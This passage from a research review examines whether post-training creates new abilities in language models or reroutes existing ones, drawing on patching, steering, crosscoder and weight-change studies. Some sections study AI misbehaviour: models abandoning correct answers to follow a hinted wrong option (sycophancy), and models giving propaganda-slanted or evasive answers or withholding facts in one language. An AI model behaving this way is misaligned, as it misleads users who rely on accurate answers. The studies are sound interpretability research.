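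On the harder problems, even the shortest chain of single steps is too long for the limit, so the model can succeed only by merging steps. For example, it could contract *bae* straight to *a*, which combines the two rules above. Pretraining contains no merged steps, and because the grammar is known, a program can check whether each merged step is valid.

Before reinforcement learning, the model solved none of the 32 problems in the two hardest groups in 1,024 attempts at each. If its true average success rate had been above roughly one in 11,000, it would very likely (95%) have succeeded at least once. After reinforcement learning, it reliably solved such problems within 16 attempts, using merged steps that it applied repeatedly across different problems. Rejection fine-tuning improved faster at first and then levelled off.

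Abdulsalam and colleagues trace the difference between the methods to invalid steps. A wrong rewrite can still end at the right symbol, and the reward doesn't penalise it. Suppose a group of *G* attempts at one problem contains *n* successes, and some pattern occurs in *k*₊ of the successes and *k*₋ of the failures. GRPO then makes the pattern more or less likely according to the sign of

*k*₊/*n* − *k*₋/(*G* − *n*).

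If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, and an invalid step occurs in 2 of the successes and 9 of the 12 failures, the step appears in 50% of successes and 75% of failures, so GRPO suppresses it. Rejection fine-tuning trains only on the four successes, half of which contain the invalid step, so the model learns to copy the step along with the rest of those attempts. In the experiment, the model trained with rejection fine-tuning tried many merged steps, but most of them were invalid.

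This is one of the clearest cases in the literature of training creating an ability, but it depends on the 256-token limit. With more room, the same problems would need only single steps, all of which the model learned in pretraining. Even so, more room might not have helped much, because the model solved only 62.5% of the easiest group in 1,024 attempts, and single steps do fit within the limit there. One could also say that reinforcement learning strengthened old skills until they combined into faster ones. Abdulsalam and colleagues hold a similar view, that training builds reliable strategies from weak ingredients in the base model. They found a similar result with Qwen3-4B, an ordinary pretrained model, on simplifying Boolean circuits.

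### How much of the combination must already be there

In other experiments, reinforcement learning did not teach models to combine skills. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models trained on separate maths skills, often to more than 69% accuracy on each, rarely solve problems that need two of the skills together. This fits Yuan and colleagues' poor result from training on single functions. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on single skills may not be enough for combined tasks, although training on combined tasks also improves the single skills.

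*Select and Improve* (2026) is a more direct challenge, because its reinforcement learning does use combined problems, which chain three to five short calculations in arithmetic over a finite set of numbers. Reinforcement learning extended the skill to longer chains if the earlier SFT data included two-part chains, but brought no improvement if the data included only single calculations, even though the model could do every part. The paper notes the tension with Yuan and colleagues and concludes that some composition in the SFT data seems essential in its setting.

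The two results may be compatible. Yuan and colleagues trained on pairs, which their model sometimes got right from the start, so training had correct answers to reward. A model that has never chained anything may fail every attempt at a chain of three to five, leaving GRPO with nothing to reward. Llama's earlier training also included nested calls in code, which could have served the same purpose as the two-part examples. Neither paper tests this explanation.

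Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, propose a similar reconciliation based on experiments that controlled pretraining, midtraining and reinforcement learning. They built reasoning tasks from explicit elementary operations and tested whether models could handle more complex combinations and unfamiliar surface contexts. Reinforcement learning produced real gains, measured with 128 attempts per problem, only when pretraining had left room for improvement and the training problems were difficult but still within the model's reach. For a skill to carry over to a new context, pretraining had to include a small amount of that context, and reinforcement learning could then extend the skill to it. For the same amount of compute, adding midtraining worked markedly better than reinforcement learning alone.

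That makes the argument over whether reinforcement learning creates abilities partly an argument about which problems the experimenters chose.

Even when models learn to combine skills in ways that generalize to new problems, they do so unevenly. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, represented solutions to Countdown problems as trees whose branches are smaller calculations. Reinforcement learning helped models solve problems with more numbers than those in training and with unfamiliar tree shapes. The models mastered shallow, balanced trees before deep, lopsided ones, and remained unreliable on right-leaning trees, even when the depth was the same. A model that had learned a fully general rule for combining calculations would not be expected to fail in this pattern. *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?* (2025) gives examples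 of a related failure, in which a base model often carried out only one of two functions it had learned when a prompt called for both. GRPO corrected some of these errors but not others.

Some combinations of abilities may be missing even after a great deal of pretraining. In the *Physics of Language Models* series, Allen-Zhu (2025) pretrained 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on one to two trillion tokens. One test gives three people's birth years, says that each of three other people was born in the same year as one of the first three, and asks a question that requires both facts. Random guessing scores 33.3%. The largest transformers scored about 50% when the text contained only these facts, but adding 500 tokens of background text brought their scores most of the way back to guessing. No other model reliably beat guessing.

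Allen-Zhu warns that it can be hard to teach a model such a skill in post-training, and recommends putting simple reasoning examples into the pretraining data well before the first trillion tokens. The scores show that a base model can train on a trillion tokens of good web text without learning a very simple skill, but they don't measure how much later training it would take to add it. The experiments on smaller models suggest that this amount will depend on whether the base model ever answers such questions correctly for the right reason.

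### Facts that a model can recall but not use

In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six models of one to eight billion parameters on facts from a biomedical and an academic database. One fact was that the gene IGFBP3 is expressed in the embryo, and another was that the drug mecasermin targets IGFBP3. Before training, the models correctly answered at most 6% of a sample of questions about facts from the databases, so they either had not learned most of the facts or could not recall them when asked directly. After training, they answered at least 97% correctly.

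The models then had to combine the two facts to answer which drug targets the genes expressed in the embryo. Accuracy on such questions was between 5% and 18%, and larger models were not much better. Models learned the facts faster with full fine-tuning than with LoRA, which uses fewer resources because it freezes the original weights and trains only small added matrices, but they weren't consistently better at using those facts. Accuracy was much higher, at 77% to 98%, on questions that asked what two items have in common, probably because the right answer was often one the model had already memorised for one of the items.

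Dai and colleagues looked for the cause with a form of activation patching they call self-patching. They ran the fine-tuned model on the chained question, copied its activations for the named item (here "embryo") from one layer, and inserted them at another layer on the same question. This adds no new information, so if the answer becomes correct, the model already held the information but at the wrong layer. With the most effective choice of layers, accuracy on chained questions rose to between 18% and 54%.

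Their explanation, the knowledge–circuit misalignment hypothesis, is that the middle layers connect facts, while fine-tuning stores new facts mainly in early or late layers. This is enough for the model to recall a fact directly, but once it can, its training error is close to zero, which leaves almost no error signal to move the information into the middle layers. In some cases further training did spread the information that far, and the model then began to answer the chained question unaided, but in others it spread only part of the way.

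The patched scores are an upper limit, because the experimenters use the correct answers to choose which layers to patch. Inserting activations from an unrelated fact raised three Qwen models' scores from 8–12% to 15–19%, while inserting activations from the right fact raised them to 44–54%. When the largest of these models reasoned step by step before answering, it got 39% of the chained questions right without any patching, compared with 12% when it answered directly and 50% with patching. Much of its failure was therefore a failure to connect the facts in one pass through the layers, since writing out the intermediate gene gives the model a second pass.

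Dai and colleagues also turned the explanation into a training method, which is better evidence than the patching because it doesn't require knowing the answers. While the model learns each fact, an extra loss term moves its middle-layer activations for the named item closer to those of a later layer. Accuracy on chained questions nearly doubled for two Qwen models and rose by about a fifth for two Llama models, and recall stayed as good as before. Applying the same term to other tokens, or between two late layers, had little or no effect.

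The same problem arises when researchers edit facts directly in the weights. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) describes models that can name a country's new prime minister after an edit but fail when asked which party the country's prime minister belongs to. Its remedy is to fine-tune on multi-step questions built from the edited fact. Fine-tuning can evidently add facts to a model while leaving its reasoning abilities in place, but the model doesn't automatically learn to reason with the new facts.

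### Small models, clean tasks and chosen learning rates

Most of these models are tiny by current standards, and the largest whose skills the researchers controlled have 8 billion parameters. Some evidence suggests that the results on composition hold at larger sizes. *Composition-RL* (2026) trains ordinary pretrained models on prompts that join two maths problems, so that the answer to one feeds into the other. Compared with training on separate problems, this raised accuracy on prompts that join three problems from 40% to 69% for a model with 4 billion parameters and from 58% to 78% for one with 30 billion. But nobody controlled what those models had seen in pretraining, so the gain doesn't show whether the skill was new.

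The settings of the training run also affect the answer. Jain and colleagues restrict their claims to fine-tuning at learning rates 10 to 1,000 times lower than in pretraining. That range covers typical SFT, but they saw disturbances at the higher of their two rates, so the wrapper result may not hold for heavier training. The length of the run can matter as much as the learning rate. In the rewriting game, merged steps became common only after about 5,000 iterations of reinforcement learning and overtook single steps at about 12,500. An experimenter who stopped at 5,000 would have seen reinforcement learning do little more than strengthen the old steps.

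Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the difference between having a skill and lacking it is seldom as clear in real reasoning as it is in clean tasks. A model trained on web text has seen fragments of many skills, some of them badly executed, and these fragments can determine the outcome of fine-tuning. In *Select and Improve*, reinforcement learning taught the model nothing at first, but it worked once the SFT data included some two-part examples.

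## What is seen inside models before and after fine-tuning

Even when a model's pretraining data are unknown, anyone with both sets of weights can compare the model before and after fine-tuning. The two versions have the same architecture, so each attention head in one has a counterpart in the other. Researchers can look for the parts that cause a change in behaviour and swap them between the two models.

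### Exchanging parts between two models

Most such studies begin with a behaviour that is easy to score, such as whether a model's answer switches from A to B after a small change to the prompt. Researchers patch the attention heads one at a time and rank them by how often this switches the answer back. They then patch the highest-ranked heads together on new prompts and compare the result with patching the same number of random heads. If a few heads account for most of the behaviour, the researchers check whether those heads also matter in the base model. They then copy the heads' activations or weights from one model into the other. If copying them from the base model makes the fine-tuned model behave like the base model, fine-tuning made its change in those heads. If the behaviour stays the same, the change is probably somewhere else.

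Two papers from 2024 are the usual references. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues studied entity tracking, which means keeping track of what is where in a text, such as which box holds the apple. They patched activations between a base model and a version fine-tuned on maths, and found that fine-tuning had strengthened a circuit the base model already had. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Andrew Lee, Bai and colleagues studied a model trained with DPO to avoid toxic text. The components that produce toxic text were still there, but the trained model bypassed them. This resembles the wrappers that Jain and colleagues found in small models.

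Both groups started from components they had already located. This approach can show that a known circuit survived or grew stronger, but it is poorly suited to finding a new circuit elsewhere in the network.

### Eight heads behind four biases

In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) follow one circuit through the stages of post-training. They study a common failure in which a model gives up a right answer because the prompt hints at a wrong one. They add one of four cues to multiple-choice questions: a user's remark such as "I think the answer is B", an earlier answer falsely attributed to the model, an irrelevant fact about the wrong option, or an example showing the same question with the wrong label. A model *caves* if it answers correctly without the cue but picks the cued option with it.

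Patching a head means replacing its output with its output on the same question without the cue. In fine-tuned Llama, Qwen and Gemma models of seven to nine billion parameters, patching eight heads reversed 69% to 92% of these switches, while patching random sets of eight reversed at most 8%. The four cues, usually treated as separate biases, rely largely on the same heads. When the researchers chose the eight heads without using one of the cues, patching them still reversed 60% to 98% of the switches for that cue in the two models they tried. The circuit was less compact in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, where patching the top eight heads reversed 44% of the switches.

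Gupta and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning had built cue-following into the heads by replacing some weights in the SFT version of Tulu 3 8B with those of its base model, Llama 3.1 8B. They replaced the query and output weights of three "reader" heads, which most often attend to the letter of the cued option, and three "writer" heads, which have a large effect when patched but mostly attend to other tokens. Query weights help determine which earlier tokens a head draws on, and output weights determine how its result enters the rest of the network. After the replacement, the model picked the cued option on 81% to 82% of the test prompts, compared with 80% before.

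When the researchers copied the first twelve layers of the SFT model into the base model, the share of cued answers in chat format rose from 21% to 90%. This suggests that much of what SFT changed is in the early layers, well before the heads that respond to the cue.

The weight copy is good evidence that post-training didn't teach these six heads to follow cues. It doesn't show that they do the same thing in both models, because a copied head still receives its input from the fine-tuned model's other layers, and a head with the same weights can behave differently on different input. Only some of the six are among the eight most influential heads, because most of the readers had little effect when patched alone.

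### Base models cave too, in plain text

Fine-tuned models seem much more prone to caving than base models, even though the circuit is already in the base model. Gupta and colleagues trace much of the difference to prompt format. Fine-tuned models are built to take prompts in a chat template, a fixed layout that marks which text is the user's and which is the assistant's. Four of the six base models rarely answered correctly with this template, even without a cue, so they had few right answers to give up. Both kinds of model can process plain text. The table shows how often each model caved on questions that both its base and fine-tuned versions answered correctly without the cue.

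| Model | Chat format, base | Chat format, fine-tuned | Plain text, base | Plain text, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0% | 62% | 70% | 62% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2% | 37% | 71% | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 48% | 75% | 58% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 46% | 14% | 51% | 19% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 20% | 15% | 25% | 8% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 19% | 77% | 33% | 43% |

In chat format, fine-tuning seems to have created Llama's tendency to cave, but in plain text, the base model caves more often than the fine-tuned one. Only OLMo 2 caves more after fine-tuning in both formats, and its increase in plain text is not statistically significant when the researchers score generated answers instead of the probabilities of the option letters.

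Very little training is needed to bring out the behaviour in chat format. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama base model with LoRA on about 200 general assistant examples, none of which contained a cue. The resulting models picked the cued option on 86% to 94% of the test prompts, compared with 80% for the Tulu model, which had SFT on 939,000 examples. The rates are high partly because another fine-tuned model had followed the cue on all of these prompts. Training on 200 examples of program code instead still gave rates of 81% to 91%. Patching the eight heads found in Meta's own fine-tuned Llama undid 54% to 73% of the switches in the models trained on assistant examples, and 37% to 58% in those trained on code.

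The models from the short runs followed cues as well as the full SFT model did, but they were worse at answering questions. Without a cue, the models trained on 200 assistant examples got 48% to 54% of the questions right, compared with 73% for the SFT model.

Some of the effect needs no fine-tuning. Putting eight turns of ordinary dialogue before the question raised the base model's rate of cued answers from 22% to 69%. The same text without the user and assistant markers had no such effect on that rate. The dialogue also made the base model better at answering in chat format. On a separate set of questions, its accuracy without a cue rose from 3% to 25%, so the dialogue worked partly by getting the model to answer at all. Still, if a suitable prompt can bring out a behaviour in a base model, that behaviour was there before fine-tuning, so rerouting describes this case well.

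### What the reinforcement learning stage changed

Gupta and colleagues found that cues raised the probability of the wrong option more after reinforcement learning, the final stage of training, than after DPO. They compared checkpoints from the two stages for Tulu 3 at two sizes and OLMo 2 at three. The effect grew in 12 of 13 comparisons, by 1 to 12 percentage points, and 11 of the increases remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

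The exception was Tulu 3 70B, where the effect did not change. But reinforcement learning had changed the 8B model's weights 45 times as much as the 70B model's, so this null result is weak evidence of what a heavier run would do at 70B. The fine-tuning recipe also matters. Meta's fine-tuned Llama starts from the same base model as Tulu 3 8B, but cues raised the probability of the wrong option by 15 to 16 points less in Meta's model than in Tulu 3 8B.

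To locate the change, the researchers swapped attention patterns between the DPO and final checkpoints of Tulu 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B. An attention pattern records how heavily a head draws on each earlier token. They ran each checkpoint with the patterns the other had produced on the same prompt, but only in the six layers just below the lowest reader head. Suppose a cue raises the probability of the wrong option by 40 points in the DPO checkpoint and by 46 points in the final one, after reinforcement learning. If the swap raises the DPO checkpoint's figure to 44, it has closed two-thirds of the gap. When the cue was a suggested answer, the swap closed 61% to 73% of the gap, in both directions and in both models.

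The whole difference is small, though, about six percentage points in a related test on the same kind of cue. Gupta and colleagues had also written down pass-or-fail rules for many of their tests, in a log without external timestamps. They report that thirteen of these rules were not met, including several for the swap and the tests around it.

| Rule set in advance | Result |
|---|---|
| The six middle layers move more than twice as much of the difference as any control set without those layers or the reader layers | Not met in Tulu, where two control sets moved 63% to 74% |
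| On two further types of cue, both control sets move less than 30% | One Tulu control set moved 47% |
| Matching the other checkpoint's reader attention moves at least 60% in all four cases | One case reached only 51% |
| Changing attention at the three reader heads alone moves at least 60% | 36% and 37% in OLMo, nothing in Tulu |
| In the base models, the cue's effect grows with each increase in the middle layers' attention to it | Met in the Llama base model; in OLMo the effect dipped at the last step |

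A plausible explanation for the failure in the first row is that both control sets happened to include layer 17, which contains Tulu's main writer head and moves about two-thirds of the difference by itself. Gupta and colleagues then drew 20 new random sets of layers for each model, leaving out layer 17 as well, and none moved as much as 30% of the difference. But they had noticed layer 17's role using the same questions, so the new test was not fully independent.

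The result for the reader heads fits less well with the simple explanation that the heads became stronger. When the researchers raised or lowered these heads' attention in Tulu to match the other checkpoint, the model's behaviour did not move towards that checkpoint's. The measure of attention is also ambiguous, because a head may attend to the letter B just because the model is about to answer B. Reinforcement learning evidently changed how strongly the model follows cues through its middle layers, but not simply by making those three heads attend more to the cue.

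The circuit also matters much less outside multiple choice. When users stated a wrong belief before an open trivia question, patching the circuit reversed 16% of the switches in a small Gemma model, while patching random heads reversed 1% to 7%. In Llama, it reversed 4 of 56, one more than the best random set. Some of these heads may mainly choose an answer letter, which users rarely ask a model to do. The large percentages therefore come from a narrow test format, and sycophancy in ordinary conversation may depend largely on other parts of the model.

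### The same answers, with a different division of labour

Copying a few heads into another model assumes that they can work there. *Same Targets, Different Computation* (Zhou, 2026) tests a similar assumption for whole blocks of layers. It splits a base model and its fine-tuned version at the same depth, usually about 60% of the way up, and joins each lower part to each upper part. This gives four models, two of them hybrids.

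The measurement uses the first token on which the base and fine-tuned models disagree. Zhou records the difference between the scores of the two competing tokens, in logits, the raw scores before the softmax. A lead of 1 logit makes one token about 2.7 times as likely as the other. Let Δ_base be the gain in the fine-tuned model's preferred token from swapping in the fine-tuned upper layers above the base model's lower layers, and let Δ_own be the gain from the same swap above the fine-tuned lower layers. The quantity of interest is

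*C* = Δ_own − Δ_base.

If *C* is near zero, the fine-tuned upper layers work about as well with the base model's lower layers as with the fine-tuned ones. A positive *C* means that the upper layers depend on changes fine-tuning made to the lower layers.

Across five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, the fine-tuned upper layers produced an average gain of 0.76 logits above the base model's lower layers and 2.44 above their own, a difference (*C*) of 1.68. For OpenMath2, a maths model, the gains on maths prompts were 3.43 logits above the base model's lower layers and 3.28 above its own, so its upper layers could use what the Llama base model already computed. Looking only inside the finished models would show a strong change in the upper layers in both cases, but not this difference.

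Released models differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to identify the cause, so Zhou ran a controlled experiment. He fine-tuned two base models to answer short problems as plain text, JSON, XML or a reversed string. He requested the format in ordinary language in one version of the training data and with a meaningless code such as "DAX" in the other. The problems and target answers were identical, and every trained model used the requested format at least 99.8% of the time. Yet *C* was higher with the codes, by an average of 5.56 logits for Qwen3 4B and 4.18 for Llama 3.1 8B, and it was higher in all six pairs of training runs.

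The familiar instruction may lead to a format the base model already represents, but the model must learn what a new code means. Two models can learn to give the same answers, one mainly by using an existing association and the other by building a new one, so it is risky to infer the mechanism from the output.

The effect ranged from 2.1 to 9.5 logits across runs, and *C* stayed negative in two of the three Llama runs with codes. Hybrids also put a model into states it never reaches in normal use. Zhou found that *C* stayed positive in the five instruction-tuned pairs wherever he split the models between 40% depth and the final layer, so the result is unlikely to be an accident of one split. The measurement covers only the choice of a single token, so it doesn't show how a hybrid would perform over a whole answer.

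### Political questions, recognised alike and answered differently

Refusal is often described as a change in what a model does with a topic it recognises. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) tests this idea on nine open models from five developers, using politically sensitive questions about China. Frank divides the process into detecting the topic, routing it to a kind of response and generating the text.

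Linear probes separated sensitive questions from matched controls with 100% accuracy at every layer Frank examined, but this doesn't show that the models themselves distinguish the two. The probes also separated food from technology perfectly, and even succeeded when he assigned the labels at random. With 48 prompts and thousands of numbers per prompt, a linear classifier can find some way to separate almost any two groups.

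A better test is to train the probe on five political topics and try it on a sixth. In eight models, average accuracy at the best layer ranged from 94% to 100%, while probes trained on random labels did no better than chance on new prompts. This is evidence of a general concept of political sensitivity, although some topics contributed only two test prompts.

The responses differed far more. Human raters read 32 Chinese-language answers from each of four models. They found propaganda in 94% of the answers from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B and 78% of those from a DeepSeek model, but rated 88% of the answers from Zhipu's GLM-4 9B as accurate. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini evaded the question 59% of the time. Another Zhipu model, GLM-Z1, answered all 32 questions accurately and in detail when asked in English, but when asked in Chinese it refused some about Tiananmen, censorship and Hong Kong. Its English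 answers show that it had the facts it withheld in Chinese.

Frank's cleanest example of detection without routing is Yi-1.5 9B, a model from the Chinese company 01.AI. Probes detected the political content, but the model never refused a political question in English and refused only 6% in Chinese. Frank concludes that post-training never taught it a policy for such questions. By the paper's own standards, this is weak evidence, because Frank excluded Yi from the main results over data quality problems and it is missing from the test on held-out topics, which is the informative one. A model can also censor its answers without refusing. Frank finds that newer Qwen models seldom refuse but consistently give answers slanted towards official positions, and he reports no slant scores for Yi.

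He also tried to change the responses by altering activations linked to political content. In three models, the number of accurate answers rose only from 15 to 17 out of 32, which slightly supports the idea that the models contained the knowledge but their policy kept it out of their answers. A fourth, Qwen3 8B, began to confuse historical events, perhaps because it stores the topic and the facts about it in overlapping ways.

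Frank says that his three stages are a descriptive framework rather than an observed circuit, and that other internal arrangements could produce the same results. He also compares finished models from different developers, and doesn't follow any of them from base model to assistant. Because developers use different pretraining data, the contrast in responses may not come from post-training alone.

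### Base models that reason when steered

Few people would call sycophancy or refusal an ability, so reasoning is a harder test of the view that fine-tuning mostly redirects abilities a model already has. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) try to rebuild a reasoning model's performance from its base model and a small number of steering vectors. A steering vector is a list of numbers added to a model's activations to encourage some behaviour. The figures below come from the updated 2026 version, which separates models trained by reinforcement learning from those trained by SFT on another model's reasoning.

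Venhoff and colleagues first use a reasoning model's activations to sort the sentences in its solutions into 5 to 15 categories, which might include checking a result, backtracking or setting a subgoal. For each category, they train a vector that makes the base model more likely to produce the token the reasoning model would have chosen. They then run both models on the same text. When the two agree on the next token, the hybrid writes it. When they disagree, the researchers use the reasoning model's activations to choose a category and add its vector to the base model's activations, and the base model writes the token.

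The measure is how much of the accuracy gap between the two models the hybrid closes. If the base model solves 40% of the problems, the reasoning model 80% and the hybrid 70%, the hybrid has closed 75% of the gap. On three sets of maths problems, hybrids closed about 76% of the gap on average for four models trained by reinforcement learning, while steering only about 5% to 12% of the tokens. For four models trained by SFT on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, the average was 11%, ranging from close to zero for the two smallest to 15% to 20% for the two largest. For QwQ-32B, which went through both kinds of training, the hybrid closed about 20% of the gap.

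Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps the base model can already perform, while SFT on another model's solutions adds new steps. The 76% result is strong evidence for the claim about reinforcement learning. So few vectors cannot contain the solutions to hundreds of problems, which means the base model must supply most of the computation.

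However, the hybrid gets far more help with timing than a general rule such as "check your result after a long calculation" would give. The full reasoning model runs alongside the base model and signals every point where its own output would have differed. A person who could solve problems only with an expert pointing out each wrong turn would lack an important part of the skill. The hybrid therefore shows that the base model can carry out the reasoning steps, but the timing comes from the trained reasoning model.

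The evidence that SFT adds new steps is weaker. A low score may mean that the reasoning model learned something new, or that a few vectors are too crude to reproduce its style of reasoning. The SFT group also learned from solutions written by a stronger model, so Li and Liu's objection applies here too. The comparison therefore can't show that SFT itself creates abilities and reinforcement learning doesn't.

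### Running the same layers in a different order

Steering changes a model's activations. Another method changes the path through the network, without changing any weights, by skipping some layers or running a short block of them twice. Štefánik, Kadlčík and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Routing as a New Dimension for Test-Time Versatility of LLMs*, call such a path a program. They search for programs that lead the model to assign high probability to the right answers on a few example questions, then use them on new questions from the same subject.

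They applied this to checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B from early pretraining to the end of post-training. A vote among 15 programs beat the normal order of layers by almost six percentage points a quarter of the way through pretraining, and by about as much at its end. After SFT, the normal order improved by seven points and the vote's advantage disappeared. It didn't return after DPO or reinforcement learning.

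Confidence jumped at the same stage. The median probability the model assigned to its own answer was about 0.6 during the main part of pretraining, 0.75 in the finished base model, 0.97 after SFT and 0.99 after reinforcement learning. Almost every answer now has a probability close to 1, so confidence is nearly useless for choosing between programs.

To test whether SFT removed the useful alternatives or only hid them, Štefánik and colleagues counted a question as solvable if the normal order or at least one of ten programs answered it correctly. They required the same program to succeed in two independent samples. With programs selected in hindsight this way, accuracy was 18 to 24 points higher than with the normal order alone at every stage of Olmo 3, including after post-training. They conclude that post-training leaves the alternative computations in place but makes them harder to select.

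That fits rerouting, but the hindsight figure is probably too high for the later stages. The second sample is meant to filter out lucky guesses, but a model with a confidence of 0.97 will usually repeat its answer, right or wrong, so a program that reaches the right option by chance will tend to pass both times. The disappearance of the vote's advantage is better evidence because it does not depend on hindsight. It suggests that after SFT the normal order may achieve some of what reordering did before, though the gains from SFT and from reordering could come from different questions. SmolLM3, a smaller model, shows similar signs, with confidence rising from 0.64 in the base model to 0.91 in the final assistant.

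### Features that only one model has

Comparisons of selected heads, vectors or layer orders can miss a change that lies elsewhere. To search more broadly, researchers can train a crosscoder, a small network that learns a shared dictionary of features from the activations of two models. A feature is a recurring pattern that may correspond to something recognisable, such as a topic or a step in a calculation. Researchers can then compare how strongly each feature figures in the two models. A ratio of 0.5 means the feature matters equally in both, while values near 0 or 1 mean it belongs almost entirely to one of them.

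Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, trained one crosscoder on a base model and its SFT version, and another on the same base model and its reinforcement-learning version. Both versions were trained on the same data, which makes the comparison fairer than one between unrelated releases. In both crosscoders, most features had a ratio close to 0.5, and the number of features fell roughly exponentially towards either extreme, where the features specific to one model lie. SFT and reinforcement learning differed strikingly at those extremes.

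The large group of features shared by both models is what we would expect if fine-tuning mostly reuses existing representations. Features found almost only in one model are harder to explain only as a change in when the model uses its abilities. Those in the fine-tuned model may be new, and those in the base model may have faded during fine-tuning.

However, counting features doesn't measure how much they matter. A rare feature could be essential to a new skill or have no effect on the model's answers, and we can only find out which by intervening on it. Crosscoders also have known artefacts, which Minder, Dumas and colleagues tried to correct in a 2025 paper on chat models. And a dictionary of separate features may miss changes in how a model coordinates them. Venhoff and colleagues make this objection, which is why they tried to rebuild the difference between two models instead of listing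 the features that differ.

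## How much fine-tuning changes the weights, and how much information it adds

Subtracting a model's original weights from its fine-tuned weights gives the exact change, and doesn't require choosing which heads or features to examine. Several papers find that this change can be very small. One could argue that if a tiny change produces a large gain, the change is too small to contain the new ability, so the model must already have had it.

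The argument assumes that a small change can't encode an ability, and it also depends on what "small" means. A change can be small in one sense but not in others, since it may affect few weights, move every weight only slightly, or take few bits to write down.

### Thirteen numbers

The older evidence comes from experiments in which researchers choose a fixed random matrix *P* and train only a short list of numbers *z*. The model's weights become θ₀ + *Pz*, where θ₀ is the list of all pretrained weights. A task's intrinsic dimension is the smallest length of *z* at which training still works well. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, cite a 2020 finding by Aghajanyan and colleagues that this length is often surprisingly small for language models.

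LoRA restricts the change to each weight matrix separately. It adds the product of two thin matrices, whose shared width is the rank. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, LoRA at rank 1 trains 8,192 numbers instead of 16.8 million, and on many tasks it does about as well as full fine-tuning. In the most extreme case that Gan and Isola cite, Morris and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematical reasoning by updating only 13 parameters.

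Thirteen numbers can hardly contain a method for solving maths problems, so the argument is strong here. But these experiments show only how small the change can be when researchers limit its size, and ordinary fine-tuning can change every weight.

### Most weights survive reinforcement learning

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) measured how many weights change during reinforcement learning, in which it includes preference methods such as DPO. In published checkpoints from before and after training, between 68.5% and 96% of the weights were the same. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained for more than 8,000 steps directly from a base model, 86% of the weights were unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

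The changed weights lay in nearly every matrix, and the changes had over 99% of the maximum possible rank. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't produce a low-rank change like LoRA's unless it is constrained to, even though a low-rank change may be enough. Mukherjee and colleagues also repeated two training runs, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. The restricted runs ended with practically the same weights as the original runs and did at least as well on every test. On MATH500, a set of competition math problems, the restricted model scored 72.2% and the model from the original run scored 69.8%.

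The number of weights that change seems to depend more on the training data than on the algorithm. SFT on a model's own correct answers left 91% of the weights unchanged in one case and 69% in another. DPO on unfamiliar answers, without SFT on similar data first, left only about 7% unchanged. A model apparently needs few weight changes to learn from text it might have written itself. The reweighting formula depends on the penalty for moving away from the base model, but that penalty made almost no difference to the share of weights left unchanged, which was 69.8% with it and 68.8% without it.

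The share of changed weights is a poor measure of new ability. Nearly everyone regards much of what SFT on chat data teaches as style and format, yet it changes far more weights than the reinforcement learning that turned DeepSeek's base model into a reasoning model. The "small" subnetworks are also large in absolute terms. In the Tulu model with 8 billion parameters, DPO changed 18.6% of the weights, or about 1.5 billion. Some of the other weights may look unchanged only because of rounding. In the 16-bit format of these checkpoints, a weight near 0.02 can change only in steps of about 0.0001, so rounding can erase smaller changes.

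### Learning by deletion

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Deleting Weights in LLM Post-Training* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes Deletion Tuning, which fine-tunes a model only by setting some of its weights to zero. Each layer of a model contains a block of neurons in addition to its attention heads, and a matrix called the gate projection controls how strongly each neuron contributes. Deletion Tuning gives every weight in that matrix a trainable score *G* and multiplies the weight by σ(α*G*), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) lies between 0 and 1. As α grows during training, the multipliers approach 0 or 1. In the finished model, weights with a positive score keep their pretrained value and the rest become zero.

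Lu and colleagues trained models this way with GRPO. They tested the Llama models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems, and the Qwen models on six maths benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | Deletion Tuning | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.2% | 54.4% | 60.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 53.5% | 81.5% | 82.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.3% | 83.6% | 83.2% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 10.4% | 17.6% | 19.0% |
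| Qwen2.5 3B | 37.7% | 42.0% | 44.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 40.2% | 52.3% | 51.9% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 44.4% | 55.4% | 54.9% |
| Qwen3 30B | 49.4% | 58.5% | 58.4% |

Deleting weights worked somewhat less well than full fine-tuning in the smaller models and matched it from 7 billion parameters upwards. In the runs with up to 8 billion parameters, it zeroed fewer than 0.05% of all weights. It also matched full fine-tuning in supervised fine-tuning on a 3B model and in self-distillation on a 7B model, where a copy of the model that sees a reference answer teaches a copy that doesn't. The files recording the deletions for self-distillation were four to seven times as large as the file for the 7B model in the table, so the change was probably less sparse in self-distillation.

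As a control, Lu and colleagues pruned the models by a standard measure of weight importance, without any training. The best of eight pruning levels stayed within 2.4 points of the original score, so the gains come from learning which weights to delete. But no particular set of weights seems essential. On Llama 3 8B, LoRA at rank 1 reached 83.4%, and training a random 0.05% of the parameters reached 83.1%.

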